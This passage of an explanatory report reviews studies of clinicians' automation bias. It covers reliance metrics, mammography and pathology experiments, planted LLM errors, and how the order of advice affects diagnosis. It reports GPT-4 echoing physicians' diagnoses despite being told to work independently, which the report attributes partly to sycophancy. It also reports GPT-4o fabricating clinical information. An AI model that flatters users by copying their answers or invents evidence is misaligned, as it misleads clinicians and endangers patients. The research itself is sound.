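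The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it would divide by zero. It can also give weights below 0 or above 1. A pathologist who reacted to the advice by dropping from 40 to 30 would have a weight of −0.5, and one who overshot to 80 would have a weight of 2. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, which hides the strongest reactions.

Some researchers use a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The pathologist who dropped to 30 moved 10 points and ended 30 points from the advice, so this measure gives 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. The pathologist appears to have accepted a quarter of the advice despite moving away from it.

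A high weight on the AI's advice can be appropriate. If the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate combination of their estimates gives the advice a weight of *c*² ÷ (*c*² + *a*²), where *c* and *a* are the typical errors of the clinician and the AI. The best weight is 0.5 if their typical errors are equal, and 0.8 if the clinician's is twice the AI's. A weight of 0.5 could therefore be sensible or far too low, depending on how accurate the AI is relative to the clinician.

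### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used both approaches in an online experiment with 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. Each estimated the tumor cell percentage in 20 tissue images without help, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Laboratories need this percentage because genetic tests can miss mutations in a sample with too few tumor cells. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half the images and considerably less accurate on the rest. In each round, participants judged half the images with a ten-second countdown.

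| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.55 | 11.74 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.29 | 12.23 |

Overall, the AI improved the estimates by a statistically significant amount. But Rosbach and colleagues reported an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, or 38 harmful switches out of 560 AI-assisted estimates. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 percent tumor cells. They didn't report how many times the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. The over-reliance rate, which divides by that smaller number, must therefore be higher than 7 percent.

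There were only 29 helpful switches, so the AI led participants across the 25 percent line in the wrong direction more often than in the right one, even though it reduced their average error. This can happen because a switch depends only on whether an estimate crosses the line. Moving from 26 to 24 percent can count as a harmful switch, even though moving from 90 to 30 percent doesn't count as a switch. For a laboratory deciding whether to run a genetic test, the switches may matter more than the average error.

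Rosbach and colleagues noted that their rate resembles the 6 to 11 percent found in earlier medical studies. The resemblance is weak evidence of a stable human tendency, because a rate calculated over all cases depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the AI in the thousand-case example were right in 80 percent of cases instead of 90, the same clinician would make 48 harmful switches instead of 24 without being any more credulous.

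The two-week gap is a bigger problem because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and no group in this experiment repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 switches would probably have happened anyway, especially close to the 25 percent line. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how large this problem can be. Clinicians in that study judged each case twice, three months apart, and changed 46 diagnoses from right to wrong. In 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their right first answer, so following the AI cannot explain the change.

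### Time pressure and experience

Participants in the pathology experiment made 19 harmful switches in 280 estimates under the time pressure of a countdown, and 19 in 280 without it. But after a harmful switch, the estimate was wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues treated this difference as descriptive and did not test its statistical significance. With 19 cases on each side and widely scattered errors, its standard error is roughly six points, so a difference of 8.4 points could easily be due to chance. They have better evidence that people rely on the AI more when hurried. Average reliance, on the variant scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant increase. In a real laboratory, time pressure comes from a backlog of cases rather than a timer on each image,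 and may have a different effect.

Participants' reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience (under 5 years to over 15), although only two participants were in the lowest group. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates also tended to rely on the AI less, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. The last result is hard to interpret because ending up close to the AI's answer may itself make people confident.

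Relying less on an AI is an advantage only if the advice people reject is mostly wrong. Roser and colleagues' counts can be used to check this for the endoscopists.

| | Adopted right advice after a wrong first diagnosis | Adopted wrong advice after a right first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| 18 non-experts | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

The experts followed wrong advice about as often as the non-experts did, but they accepted less of the right advice. Four experts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the otology professors in the middle ear study were similarly reluctant.

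### When there is no first judgment

Clinicians often see advice before they have made up their minds. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that followed a doctor's conversation with a simulated patient and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations, and the researchers randomly chose which ones would include the assistant. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

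When the assistant displayed a wrong diagnosis, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 percent. The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the doctors could not see it, and their leading diagnosis matched its wrong one in 19 of 47, or 40 percent. Many of the same symptoms evidently misled both the doctors and the software, so the 57 percent alone does not measure over-reliance. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3 to 37. The experiment therefore leaves open whether seeing the wrong diagnosis had any effect.

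A hidden AI of this kind is a good substitute for a first judgment. It can show that a group made more errors because of the advice, but not which doctors changed their decisions in which consultations. The assistant's suggestions also depended on what the doctor asked, and doctors who could see the suggestions may have asked different questions. The wrong suggestions in the two groups may therefore have come from somewhat different cases.

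The figures are even harder to interpret without any such comparison. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it did not. That gap may be partly because the children the AI misdiagnosed were hard for anyone to diagnose. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. We cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone how many would have chosen the same wrong answer without the AI.

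Asking clinicians for a judgment before they see the AI's advice can change the behavior under study. Clinicians who have committed to an answer have already thought about the case and may be reluctant to change it. An experiment that requires this step may therefore underestimate over-reliance in hospitals where the AI's answer appears first.

### Errors of omission

The before-and-after design is especially poor at measuring omission errors. A radiologist who trusts the software may search an unmarked scan less thoroughly. But in this design the radiologist first reads every scan unaided, so the thorough search is finished before they see the software's output. The design can detect when a radiologist drops a finding because the software did not mark it, but it can't detect findings the radiologist would have missed by relying on the software from the start.

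Researchers can compare how often people with and without the software detect problems it fails to flag, but they need a great many cases. Suppose the software misses two cancers in every 1,000 screening scans, and radiologists working alone would find half of those. Collecting 100 such cancers takes about 50,000 scans. If radiologists using the software find 35 of the 100 instead of 50, it has caused 15 omission errors, but researchers can't tell which 15 of the 65 missed cancers the radiologists would otherwise have found. Experimenters can plant errors in a smaller set of scans, but radiologists who see unusually many errors may become more watchful.

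In everyday care, the hospital also has to identify the cases the AI missed. A reviewer who checks only how staff responded to sepsis alerts will not find the patients whose sepsis triggered no alert.

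## What happens when the AI is wrong

Researchers usually study wrong advice by giving clinicians cases with known answers and attaching a wrong AI recommendation to some of them. They then compare the clinicians' answers with those they give after correct advice or no advice. This makes the effect of wrong advice easy to measure, but the researchers choose how often the tool fails and how believable its errors are. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a wrong recommendation affects a clinician's judgment than of how often patients are harmed as a result.

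The problem is older than modern AI. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and reviewed the 74 that met their criteria. They noted that decision support usually improved performance overall, but that researchers often failed to recognize the new errors it introduced. The bias varied with people's experience of the task, their trust in the system and their confidence, as well as with workload, time pressure and task complexity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that the size and persistence of the bias depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

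### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

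| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The tool was right on the first ten images, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. By Laplace's rule of succession, an adviser that has been right ten times out of ten has an 11-in-12 chance, or 92 percent, of being right again. After those ten images, the tool was right only 70 percent of the time. The radiologists could check its suggestions against the mammogram, but even the very experienced ones chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send women for unnecessary tests.

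The fall in accuracy from about 80 percent to 20 overstates the harm, because the radiologists never read the images without AI. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60 percent of the time on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and right suggestions would have raised it by 20. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was also simulated. The radiologists believed the advice came from a new product.

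Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham supplied the missing comparison in July 2026, using a commercial tool. Ten readers judged the mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks on screen, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it had marked something suspicious.

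Readers working alone typically found 71 percent of the 14 cancers the AI missed, or about ten. With the AI, they found 39 percent, or five or six. The usual before-and-after design captures such omission errors poorly, but they are visible here because the study included a separate unaided reading.

On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers did better with the AI than without it, correctly clearing 39 percent rather than 21 percent. Low suspicion scores from the AI may have reassured readers about something that had worried them. For example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked one image when working alone, but only two did so after seeing the AI's marks, which scored no higher than 35 out of 100.

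Both results mean that readers called fewer women back in the second round. The AI's influence is the most likely reason, but because every reader did the rounds in the same order, they could also have become less cautious for some other reason. If readers found more of the AI-marked cancers in the second round, a general drop in caution could not explain the results.

Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These changes were statistically significant but small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers. Readers probably looked at many of the tumors and dismissed them, although an average over a whole mammogram could hide a bigger change at the tumor itself.

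### Why wrong advice hurts more than right advice helps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The figures below come from *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

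| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, almost four times the 2.9-point gain from the standard model. Adding explanations reduced the loss by about two points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

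Much of the imbalance between the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice arises because clinicians were usually right on their own. They would have been wrong without advice 27 percent of the time, so right advice could help only in those cases, while wrong advice could do damage in the other 73 percent. Suppose that the standard model was always right, the biased one was always wrong, and clinicians were equally willing to adopt either one's advice when it contradicted them. The loss would then be about 2.7 times the gain (73 ÷ 27). A skilled clinician therefore has more to lose from wrong advice than to gain from right advice, even if bad advice sways them no more easily than good.

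The same figures give a rough break-even point. If a share *x* of a tool's predictions are of the biased kind, average accuracy changes by 2.9(1 − *x*) − 11.3*x* percentage points, which is positive when *x* is below about 20 percent. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that clinicians would respond to a rare error as they did to a common one.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Limited room for improvement explains this result less well than it explains Jabbour's, because novices are often wrong. The students may have lacked the knowledge to use a good explanation.

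In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, 223 physicians and nurses made 1,338 judgments about images of wounds. Accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the overall effect was unclear. Kücking and colleagues found that a clinician's age, profession and stated trust in AI had no significant effect, so a hospital could not have used a staff survey of these traits to predict who would follow wrong advice.

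### Physicians trained to evaluate AI

Clinicians might do better than these results suggest once they understand what AI gets wrong. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician in the trial had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference material.

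The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One case concerned a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which muscles tire with use. The planted advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited an electrical muscle test result that did not appear in the case (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*).

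Three graders scored the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. According to the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

| | Sound advice throughout | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
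|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals are from the preprint. Both differences are averages over all six cases, but only three cases contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points (2 × 14.0) on the cases that contained them. The standard deviation was 30.5 points among physicians who received errors and 19.7 among the rest, which fits a large drop on some answers and none on others.

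The effect was probably greater on physicians who read the bad advice. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the others lost no points, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per flawed case (28 ÷ 0.7).

The assumption about the sound cases could be wrong in either direction. A physician who caught one planted error might have begun to doubt good advice too, or had less time for other cases because of the extra checking. Some of the 14-point loss would then have come from the sound cases, and the loss on the flawed cases would have been less than 28 points. If the errors instead made physicians more careful on every case, the loss on the flawed cases would have been more than 28 points.

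The trial cannot show whether AI training affects automation bias, because all the physicians took the course. Without it, they might have lost 40 points per flawed case, or 20. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nevertheless took the trial to show that training made no difference. Bihorac drew the narrower conclusion, which the results support, that even trained physicians' reasoning depended on the advice available to them. The same group's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning, again on physicians who had all had AI training.

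The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have been better off ignoring a tool that was wrong half the time, or how much the correct advice helped. If physicians would have scored 75 percent on their own, the tool with planted errors did them almost no net harm, but if they would have scored 85 percent, it did as much harm as the comparison between the two groups suggests.

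An error rate of one in two is also far higher than a hospital should accept. If every wrong answer lowers the score by 28 points and a tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the average loss compared with sound advice is 1.4 points per case. A hospital could easily miss that in its overall results, though it would matter to the patients affected. The loss per error might also be larger for a more accurate tool, because clinicians would have less reason to check it. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes, but the researchers chose the planted errors, so the findings depend less on the model's quality than they would if the study had tested the model's own mistakes.

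### Is "automation bias" the right name?

The diagnosis researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from a colleague does the same harm as wrong information from an AI, so "automation bias" may be the wrong name. A resident who hears from a trusted senior physician that a patient has a nerve disease may also stop looking for another explanation. None of the experiments by Dratsch, Jabbour's team or Qazi's team shows that clinicians would have resisted the same wrong advice from a person.

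Automation bias usually means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, whether or not the person would make the same mistake with a colleague's advice. But the name implies that automation is the cause, and this affects how hospitals respond. If clinicians are too ready to accept advice from any source, a course on the failings of LLMs will address only part of the problem. Hospitals would also have to teach people to question a referral letter or a diagnosis handed over at the end of a shift.

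A decisive experiment would give the same cases to five groups of clinicians. One group would work unaided, and the other four would receive either right or wrong advice, in identical words, from either an AI or a colleague. The researchers would tell all four that their adviser had been right equally often in the past. They would then measure, for each source, how much more accurate clinicians were with right advice than with wrong advice. A difference of 30 points for both sources would mean that clinicians gave them the same weight, so the fact that advice came from an AI would not explain their reliance on it. If the difference were 40 points for the AI and 30 for the colleague, clinicians would be giving advice more weight because it came from an AI.

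Such an experiment would need about 584 flawed cases per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in scores between physicians given wrong AI advice and those given wrong human advice. This assumes that scores vary as much as they did among the physicians who received errors in Qazi's trial. If each physician saw three flawed cases, that would mean about 195 physicians per group, and more if a physician's answers tend to be similar across cases.

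The closest existing test is a chest X-ray experiment by Susanne Gaube's team. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a colleague, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) also notes. This result supports Zwaan and colleagues, at least on the effect of a label.

Labels leave out much of what distinguishes a colleague's advice from an AI's, such as the colleague's hesitation, so a second stage of the experiment should use real conversations. Even if clinicians trusted both equally, AI errors would still deserve separate attention. A fault in widely used software can mislead thousands of clinicians in the same way, and asking another clinician who uses the same tool will not reveal it.

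### Do clinicians notice the errors?

Clinicians can protect patients from a faulty tool by catching a wrong answer in the case at hand, or by learning over many cases that the tool is unreliable and giving it less weight. The evidence on how well they catch individual wrong answers is discouraging, at least for clinicians early in their careers.

Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. The model had hallucinated, or made up, some of it. The clinicians detected 15.8 percent of these fabrications, and 13 percent of the clinicians caught none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

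Adding reviewers would help only to a limited extent. If four people read the same text and each independently caught 15.8 percent of the fabrications, together they would catch about half (1 − 0.842⁴ ≈ 0.50). In practice they would catch fewer, because a fabrication that sounds right to one clinician will usually sound right to the others. Each might also read less carefully if they knew that three others were checking.

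A detection rate is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate. Clinicians who catch 15.8 percent of fabrications and wrongly object to 1 percent of true statements are slow to object but discerning. If they instead object to 15 percent of true statements, they can hardly tell true statements from fabrications. Encouraging clinicians to be more suspicious would help in the first case but mainly slow them down in the second.

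Fabrications also differ in how much work it takes to expose them. In the planted myasthenia gravis case, a physician only had to look for the muscle test to find that it was missing. Ashoo distinguishes such checks of a source from two harder ones: whether the AI has interpreted its sources correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. A physician may have to read several studies to do either, and Ashoo observes that it is then unclear how much work the AI has saved.

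Clinicians' confidence gives them little warning that the AI is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants reported more confidence with the AI than without it (1.33 vs. 1.09 on the study's scale), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.058). Their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

### Learning from how patients fare

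Physicians can discover a tool's failures from patient outcomes even when each answer looks plausible. If the tool predicts that a drug will work for one group of patients but not another, a physician can give it to both groups and see who recovers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants, that tested whether physicians learn from such evidence.

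The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labeled 30 patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

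At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
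| Experiment 2: given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

By the end of the first experiment, the physicians believed that the drug worked better in patients the AI had labelled sensitive, and they had withheld an effective treatment from almost half of the others. In the second, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

By following the AI's labels, physicians helped make them look correct. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from how many patients in each group got the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare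 recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

Even that comparison would have been noisy, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone can easily produce a difference in recovery rates of up to 28 percentage points in either direction. One physician's experience therefore could not rule out a real difference of 18 or 19 points, which is about what the average ratings imply. Vinas and colleagues asked for ratings only at the end, so the physicians may also have started out expecting a much larger difference and learned a good deal. If a hospital pooled the records of 20 such physicians, the margin would fall to about six points, small enough to detect labels as misleading as these.

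The belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 "lowly sensitive" patients, left 19 untreated, and saw the same recovery rate with and without the drug. That is a reasonable test of a drug, yet the average rating was 47. Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and reported how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug added. In both experiments, 70 percent of treated patients recovered, and the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70. But this misunderstanding cannot explain why physicians rated the drug lower for the "lowly sensitive" group, where treated patients recovered just as often.

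Vinas and colleagues acknowledged that deferring to a classification system can be sensible for someone who knows nothing about the disease, and that doctors learn to follow established systems unless they have strong reason not to. They did not describe how the AI had been developed or tested, and participants probably assumed it had been validated. Telling them it was experimental might have made them more attentive to the results. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability did not predict how far they followed it.

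The team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification that they did not explicitly present as an AI's. This also favors Zwaan and colleagues' view, although the two sets of participants differed in more than how the classification was presented to them. A direct test would be to tell half of a group of physicians that the classifications came from an AI and the other half that they came from a committee of specialists.

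### When a reliable tool gets worse

Unlike the invented drug's labels, which were worthless from the start, a hospital tool may work well for months and then decline, for example after an update or a change in the patients it is used on. Schlicker and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 48 physicians, who listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. According to Bihorac, physicians who recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's were not more accurate overall.

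That is a disappointing result, because an independent first judgment gives a physician something to compare with the AI's answer. But disagreement is a weak sign that the AI has become less accurate. Suppose a physician is right in 80 percent of cases, and the AI's accuracy falls from 90 percent to 60 percent. If there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, they will disagree in 44 percent of cases, up from 26 percent. Over 20 cases, the expected number of disagreements rises only from about five to about nine. If the physician also learned the true diagnoses, the expected number of known AI errors would rise from two to eight.

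| Rule for suspecting a decline after 20 cases | False alarm if the AI is still 90% accurate | Detects a fall to 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 disagreements with the physician | 5% | 55% |
| At least 5 known AI errors | 4% | 95% |

A physician without feedback would therefore miss even this steep decline almost half the time, and a smaller decline would be harder to notice. Recording first judgments is probably more useful if the hospital also tells physicians which answers were right, but this is still a prediction from the arithmetic.

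The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, ten of which described over-reliance or related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust sharply after seeing a tool make errors, even when its performance stayed within expected bounds. This is the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst's team described.

The visibility of the errors may help explain why these findings differ from Vinas's. When a chatbot recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic, the mistake is obvious, and the clinician may distrust the tool for a long time. When a label is wrong only on average, no single case shows the error, because some patients in either group will recover and others will not. Clinicians may therefore abandon a good tool after one memorable failure and keep using a bad one.

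### Errors in ordinary care

Experiments with planted errors do not imply that AI makes clinicians worse on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from the same year which found that clinicians with LLM assistance outperformed clinicians working alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the studies had a substantial risk of bias, including from journals' tendency to publish favorable results. Even when AI improves average performance, it can also seriously harm the patients whose cases it gets wrong. In the thousand-case example, a gain of 84 correct answers came with 24 harmful switches.

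Evidence of harm to real patients is harder to get than evidence from written cases, because someone has to establish afterwards that the software was wrong, that the clinician accepted its answer and that treatment followed. One well-documented example is the computer reading that an electrocardiogram machine prints alongside a heart tracing. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on the use of LLMs in infectious disease consultations, summarizes a study of tracings that the software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

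If both figures refer to all the misread tracings, about two in five of the errors that clinicians accepted led to unnecessary treatment. The drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

Clinicians rejected the other three quarters of the wrong readings, so they caught errors much more often than the junior clinicians who looked for fabrications in GPT-4o's answers. This is probably partly because the tracing is on the same page as the computer's reading, physicians learn to interpret tracings as students, and they have long known that the software makes mistakes. A clinician who asks an LLM about an unfamiliar disease usually has none of these advantages.

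## Ways of presenting advice that change reliance

Designers can try to give users of newer AI tools some of the advantages that help physicians catch wrong electrocardiogram readings by changing when the advice appears, adding a warning or an explanation, or requiring the clinician to do something before accepting it. Hospitals can also train people, individually or in teams.

Any of these measures might reduce harmful switches simply by making clinicians follow the AI less, which would also reduce helpful switches. The aim is to make clinicians more selective, and researchers can show that a measure does this only by testing it with both right and wrong advice.

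### Who gives the first opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, consult an AI system either before or after answering on their own. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. One group of 27 saw the diagnoses and next steps it suggested before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as UpToDate, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In both groups, the system could then list where the physician's opinion and its own agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases.

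| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favor of the AI going first. When the advice is this good, answering before seeing it is unlikely to raise a physician's average score by much and could lower it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

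*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia University, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. This was true even of the physicians, who deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first. Deferring generally helped the physicians, because the AI usually did better than they did and nobody had planted errors in its advice. The argument for forming one's own view first, however, is mainly about cases where the advice is bad.

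Deferring to the AI more often can raise average accuracy and still harm more patients. In the thousand-case example, the clinician judges first, then adopts the AI's answer in 60 percent of the cases where only the AI is right and in 30 percent of the cases where only the clinician is right. Suppose that seeing the AI's answer first raises these shares to 80 and 60 percent.

| | Clinician first | AI first |
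|---|---|---|
| Correct answers if the AI is 90% accurate | 884 | 896 |
| Correct answers if the AI is 80% accurate | 848 | 832 |
| Right answers lost to bad advice if the AI is 90% accurate | 24 | 48 |
| Right answers lost to bad advice if the AI is 80% accurate | 48 | 96 |

With these numbers, showing the AI's answer first is better on average if the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time, but it doubles the losses from bad advice no matter how accurate the AI is.

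In a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine that Bihorac describes, W. Michael Brode recommends that physicians form an assessment before they consult AI and that developers build this step into their software. Everett's results don't suggest that this would raise average scores. Research on older diagnostic software supports the opposite order. Suggestions improved accuracy significantly when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards, as Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues note in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

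Brode's advice makes more sense for a tool whose accuracy is unknown or may be falling. However, recording a judgment first did not make the physicians in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment more accurate overall. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) adds an educational argument, warning that trainees who always see the AI's list of possible diagnoses first get no practice making their own.

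Recording clinicians' answers before they see the AI's also lets a hospital see what the advice changed. When physicians in Everett's study answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

The main drawback is time. Physicians who went first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was significant. Over 20 such cases in a day, that would add about half an hour.

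### When the AI has seen the physician's answer

The order of opinions also affects the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's three diagnoses with the AI's list in a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. All three appeared on the AI's list in 48 percent of cases when the AI had received them beforehand, and in 3 percent when it gave its list first. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

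The researchers had not planned this analysis and the sample was small, but the difference between 14 cases out of 29 and one is too large to be explained by chance. They had also told the model to disregard the physician's answers when making its own assessment. LLMs tend to agree with their users, probably in part because developers train them on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. Some of the overlap may instead have occurred because the system's next task was to comment on the physician's diagnoses.

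Whatever the cause, agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the physician is right. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 80 percent of the time and an AI's is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they name the same wrong diagnosis half the time. If the AI works independently and agrees with the physician, the shared diagnosis is right 99 percent of the time (0.72 ÷ 0.73). If the AI instead repeats the physician's answer in 40 percent of cases and works independently in the rest, a shared diagnosis is right only 90 percent of the time (0.752 ÷ 0.838). The physician sees the same agreement in both situations, but the shared diagnosis is about seven times as likely to be wrong in the second.

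Software can keep the physician and the AI from influencing each other by having the AI analyze the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until the physician has committed to one. In principle, this is better than either order in Everett's trial. Bihorac proposes that hospitals ask vendors to demonstrate this arrangement and show what happens when the two opinions differ. Today's models may also copy the physician's diagnosis less than the version of GPT-4 that Everett's physicians used in the winter of 2024–25. A hospital can easily check this by submitting the same cases with and without a physician's diagnosis, including some diagnoses that are wrong.

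### Warnings

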